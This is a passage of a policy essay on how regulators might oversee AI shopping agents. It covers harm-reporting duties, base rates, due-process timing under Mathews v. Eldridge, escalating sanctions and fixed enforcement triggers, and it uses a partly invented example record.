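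The model's supplier should be held responsible for a defect that appears in many products. If twenty shopping services use the same model and each makes nine harmful purchases, someone has to combine the companies' reports to see all 180. If only one service makes harmful purchases, the fault more likely lies in that company's product, and an order against the model would punish the other nineteen companies.

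Someone therefore has to collect reports from both kinds of company. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose a national system for reporting harm from AI. They note that companies adapting a general model can introduce new risks but are too numerous to regulate easily. They suggest that reporting could be mandatory for the main developers and voluntary for users and companies that build on the models. For a shopping agent, this would put the duty on the wrong company, since the model's supplier may never learn that a customer did not want what the agent bought. A product company that lets an agent spend money should have to report too.

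Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. A separate system, rather than the agent itself, would log the agent's actions. In a dispute between the supplier and the product company, the register would show who had approved the agent's access to users' cards. The log could show whether the order came from the model's output or from an error in the product's software.

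### Who holds the totals

The product company knows how many sessions its agent handled, and the supplier knows how many requests its model answered. Shops have records of what the agent ordered, and card companies know which payments customers disputed. A regulator has none of this information unless a law requires someone to provide it.

Gailmard and colleagues drew on 21 studies of American reporting systems in areas such as medicine and transport. They warn that reports of harm cannot show the size of a risk without base rates, and they leave this problem unsolved. For an AI model, base rates include how widely people use it and how often they make a certain kind of request.

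For the shopping agent, counting total sessions would be misleading. If the agent reached the point of payment in only 2 million of its 40 million sessions, it made a harmful purchase about once in 220,000 opportunities, compared with once in 4.4 million total sessions. The law should therefore require the product company to report attempted payments for each model version and to keep the records an auditor would need to check the number.

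The count of failures also needs checking. Gailmard and colleagues point out that reporting works only if people recognise that something has gone wrong. Many people will miss a $9 subscription, even though most would notice a $2,000 sofa. Card companies' records of disputed payments would provide a count that the agent's maker does not control, much as the cameras on Austin's school buses did for Waymo. Those records also include ordinary fraud and buyers who changed their minds, so investigators would have to examine a sample.

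Gailmard and colleagues would protect companies that report promptly, unless they were wilfully negligent or guilty of misconduct. They describe, among other systems, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the Federal Aviation Administration. People who report to it are immune from enforcement, including suspension of their flying certificates. This immunity can encourage pilots to admit mistakes, but similar immunity for a company should not prevent a regulator from restricting its defective shopping agent.

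### How much process is due before a loss

Once a regulator has the figures, it has to decide whether to hear the company before or after stopping the agent. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the leading American case on timing, the government had ended a man's disability benefits, and he argued that he should have had a full hearing first. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because recipients could see the evidence and reply in writing before losing their benefits, and could have a full hearing later. If he won that hearing, he would receive all the money he had missed.

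The Court did not turn its three factors (the private interest, the risk of error and the government's interest) into a formula, but a regulator could use a rough one. Let *d* be the amount by which a safeguard lowers the chance of a wrongful stop, *W* the cost of such a stop, *C* the cost of the safeguard, and *H* the harm that occurs while the regulator waits. The safeguard is worth having if

*d* × *W* > *C* + *H*.

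Suppose a month's suspension would cost the shopping company $10 million, and giving the company five days to reply in writing would cut the chance of a mistaken suspension from 30 to 20 per cent. Allowing the reply would save the company $1 million on average by avoiding mistaken suspensions. At the agent's usual rate, five days' delay would lead to an average of a quarter of a harmful purchase, or about $500 in losses, so the regulator should wait for the reply. But if a faulty update were causing a thousand $200 purchases an hour, the same delay would cost $24 million, and the regulator should stop the agent before hearing the reply.

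The company's case for a prior hearing is stronger than Eldridge's in one respect, because nobody will compensate it for customers it loses during a mistaken suspension. But the hearing can be short. The Court cited an earlier case in which a state had to hold a hearing before revoking a driving licence, but needed to find only probable cause that the driver was at fault.

In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied *Mathews* to an AI developer in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, partly because officials feared that the company could disable or alter its models during military operations. The court found that this fear rested on a misunderstanding, because Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic could easily have explained this if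 officials had given it notice. The Pentagon also worried about hidden flaws in future models, but the court saw no urgency because the Pentagon decides when to deploy them. Similarly, a regulator that must approve version 4 of the shopping agent does not need to suspend version 3 over fears about version 4.

It is unclear how far the ruling applies to permission to deploy. Anthropic had lost its good name and its eligibility for federal work, and the court did not decide whether it had also lost property. A company that never needed a licence to sell its agent may find it harder to show that the Constitution protects its freedom to sell it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), a federal appeals court in a parallel case had declined in April to block the designation temporarily.

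Critics of *Mathews* object that it reduces fairness to a calculation. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Mashaw argues that the Court focused on technique and neglected the values that due process protects. One such value might be a person's right to know why the government is acting against them, even if the explanation changes nothing. This matters more for a man losing his benefits than for a company losing sales. But a court using the test could also overlook disabled users who depend on the agent to shop, because they are not parties to the case.

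### Escalating sanctions

*Mathews* helps a regulator decide when to hear the company, but not which sanction to use. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) recommends starting with persuasion and moving to harsher measures only if the company does not comply. In their example, the regulator moves from persuasion to a warning letter, then to civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence and finally permanent revocation. They also recommend that the regulator forgive, returning to milder measures when the company cooperates.

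They argue that a regulator whose only power is revocation often cannot use it, because revocation seems too drastic for anything but the worst offences. Companies know this, so they have little reason to fear the regulator. A wider range of sanctions makes each threat more believable. Starting gently can also produce better evidence. In Braithwaite's research on nursing homes, staff gave friendly inspectors information that could then support tougher enforcement.

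For the shopping agent, the steps might be:

1. a written demand to correct the fault, after the first harmful purchase
2. confirmation of every purchase, if a fix fails
3. a spending limit and a ban on new users, if the fault still causes harm
4. suspension of purchasing, with the agent still able to recommend products
5. revocation

Under this scheme, the regulator would have required confirmation during version 2, which might have prevented the later purchases. The regulator would escalate because repairs had failed, so it would not have to decide how many failures in 40 million sessions are too many.

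Baldwin and Black (2008) point out in *Really Responsive Regulation* that step-by-step escalation can be dangerously slow when a failure could be catastrophic. They add that returning to milder sanctions is difficult because harsh ones can damage the relationship a regulator needs for milder ones to work. Competition may also influence a company more than its regulator does. John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* web page lists later research as evidence that the approach is effective, but these objections could hold even if it works in ordinary cases.

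Another problem with this approach is that threats, which can make an unwilling company try harder, don't help one that is already trying but doesn't know how to stop its model from misreading questions. If the regulator has good evidence that a company is in this position, it should skip the spending limit and suspend purchasing until someone finds a repair that works.

A regulator may also have every step available and fail to use the last one. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank, used many of them and expressed concern for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

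### Fixed triggers and case-by-case judgment

A fixed trigger requires officials to act when a number passes a limit. Without one, they usually have a plausible reason to wait, such as the company's promise of another fix or the hope that the next report may make things clearer. Officials had little choice after Supreme Beef failed a third set of tests, but no numerical limit required them to act at the Boar's Head plant. With a trigger, companies also know in advance what will happen, and it is harder for a regulator to favour one of them.

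The case for judgment is that a number can measure the wrong thing, as the Salmonella tests did at Supreme Beef. A count of harmful purchases could similarly include purchases a thief made with a user's password. Companies can also manage their figures to stay below a limit, for example by releasing a new version or adding trivial sessions. And as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, "Rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it," in this case to the people who define and measure the trigger.

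A better rule would use a trigger to compel a decision without dictating what it should be. Once a service passed the limit, the regulator would have ten working days to restrict it, suspend it or leave it alone, and would have to publish its reasons. For the shopping agent, any of three events could start the clock:

- a harmful purchase from a cause the company said it had fixed
- more than an agreed number of harmful purchases per million attempted payments
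- a late report of a serious failure

The regulator could check each of these without first deciding who was to blame. In the invented record, the regulator would have had to make a decision about the question defect during version 2. It might reasonably have waited for the second fix, but it could hardly have given the same reason for waiting again after version 3 failed. The OCC's former presumption of further action against persistently weak banks worked somewhat like this.

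The risk is that officials will choose to do nothing every time. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to act, as well as its decisions to intervene. A default would also help. If the regulator missed its deadline, users would have to confirm every purchase until it decided. The default should be no harsher, because nobody would yet have judged the case.

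The limits also have to be high enough for officials to give each case proper attention. If a regulator oversees 1,000 agents and one in twenty exceeds a limit each year, it has about one case a week to decide. If half do, it has nearly ten, and officials will soon be approving them without much thought.
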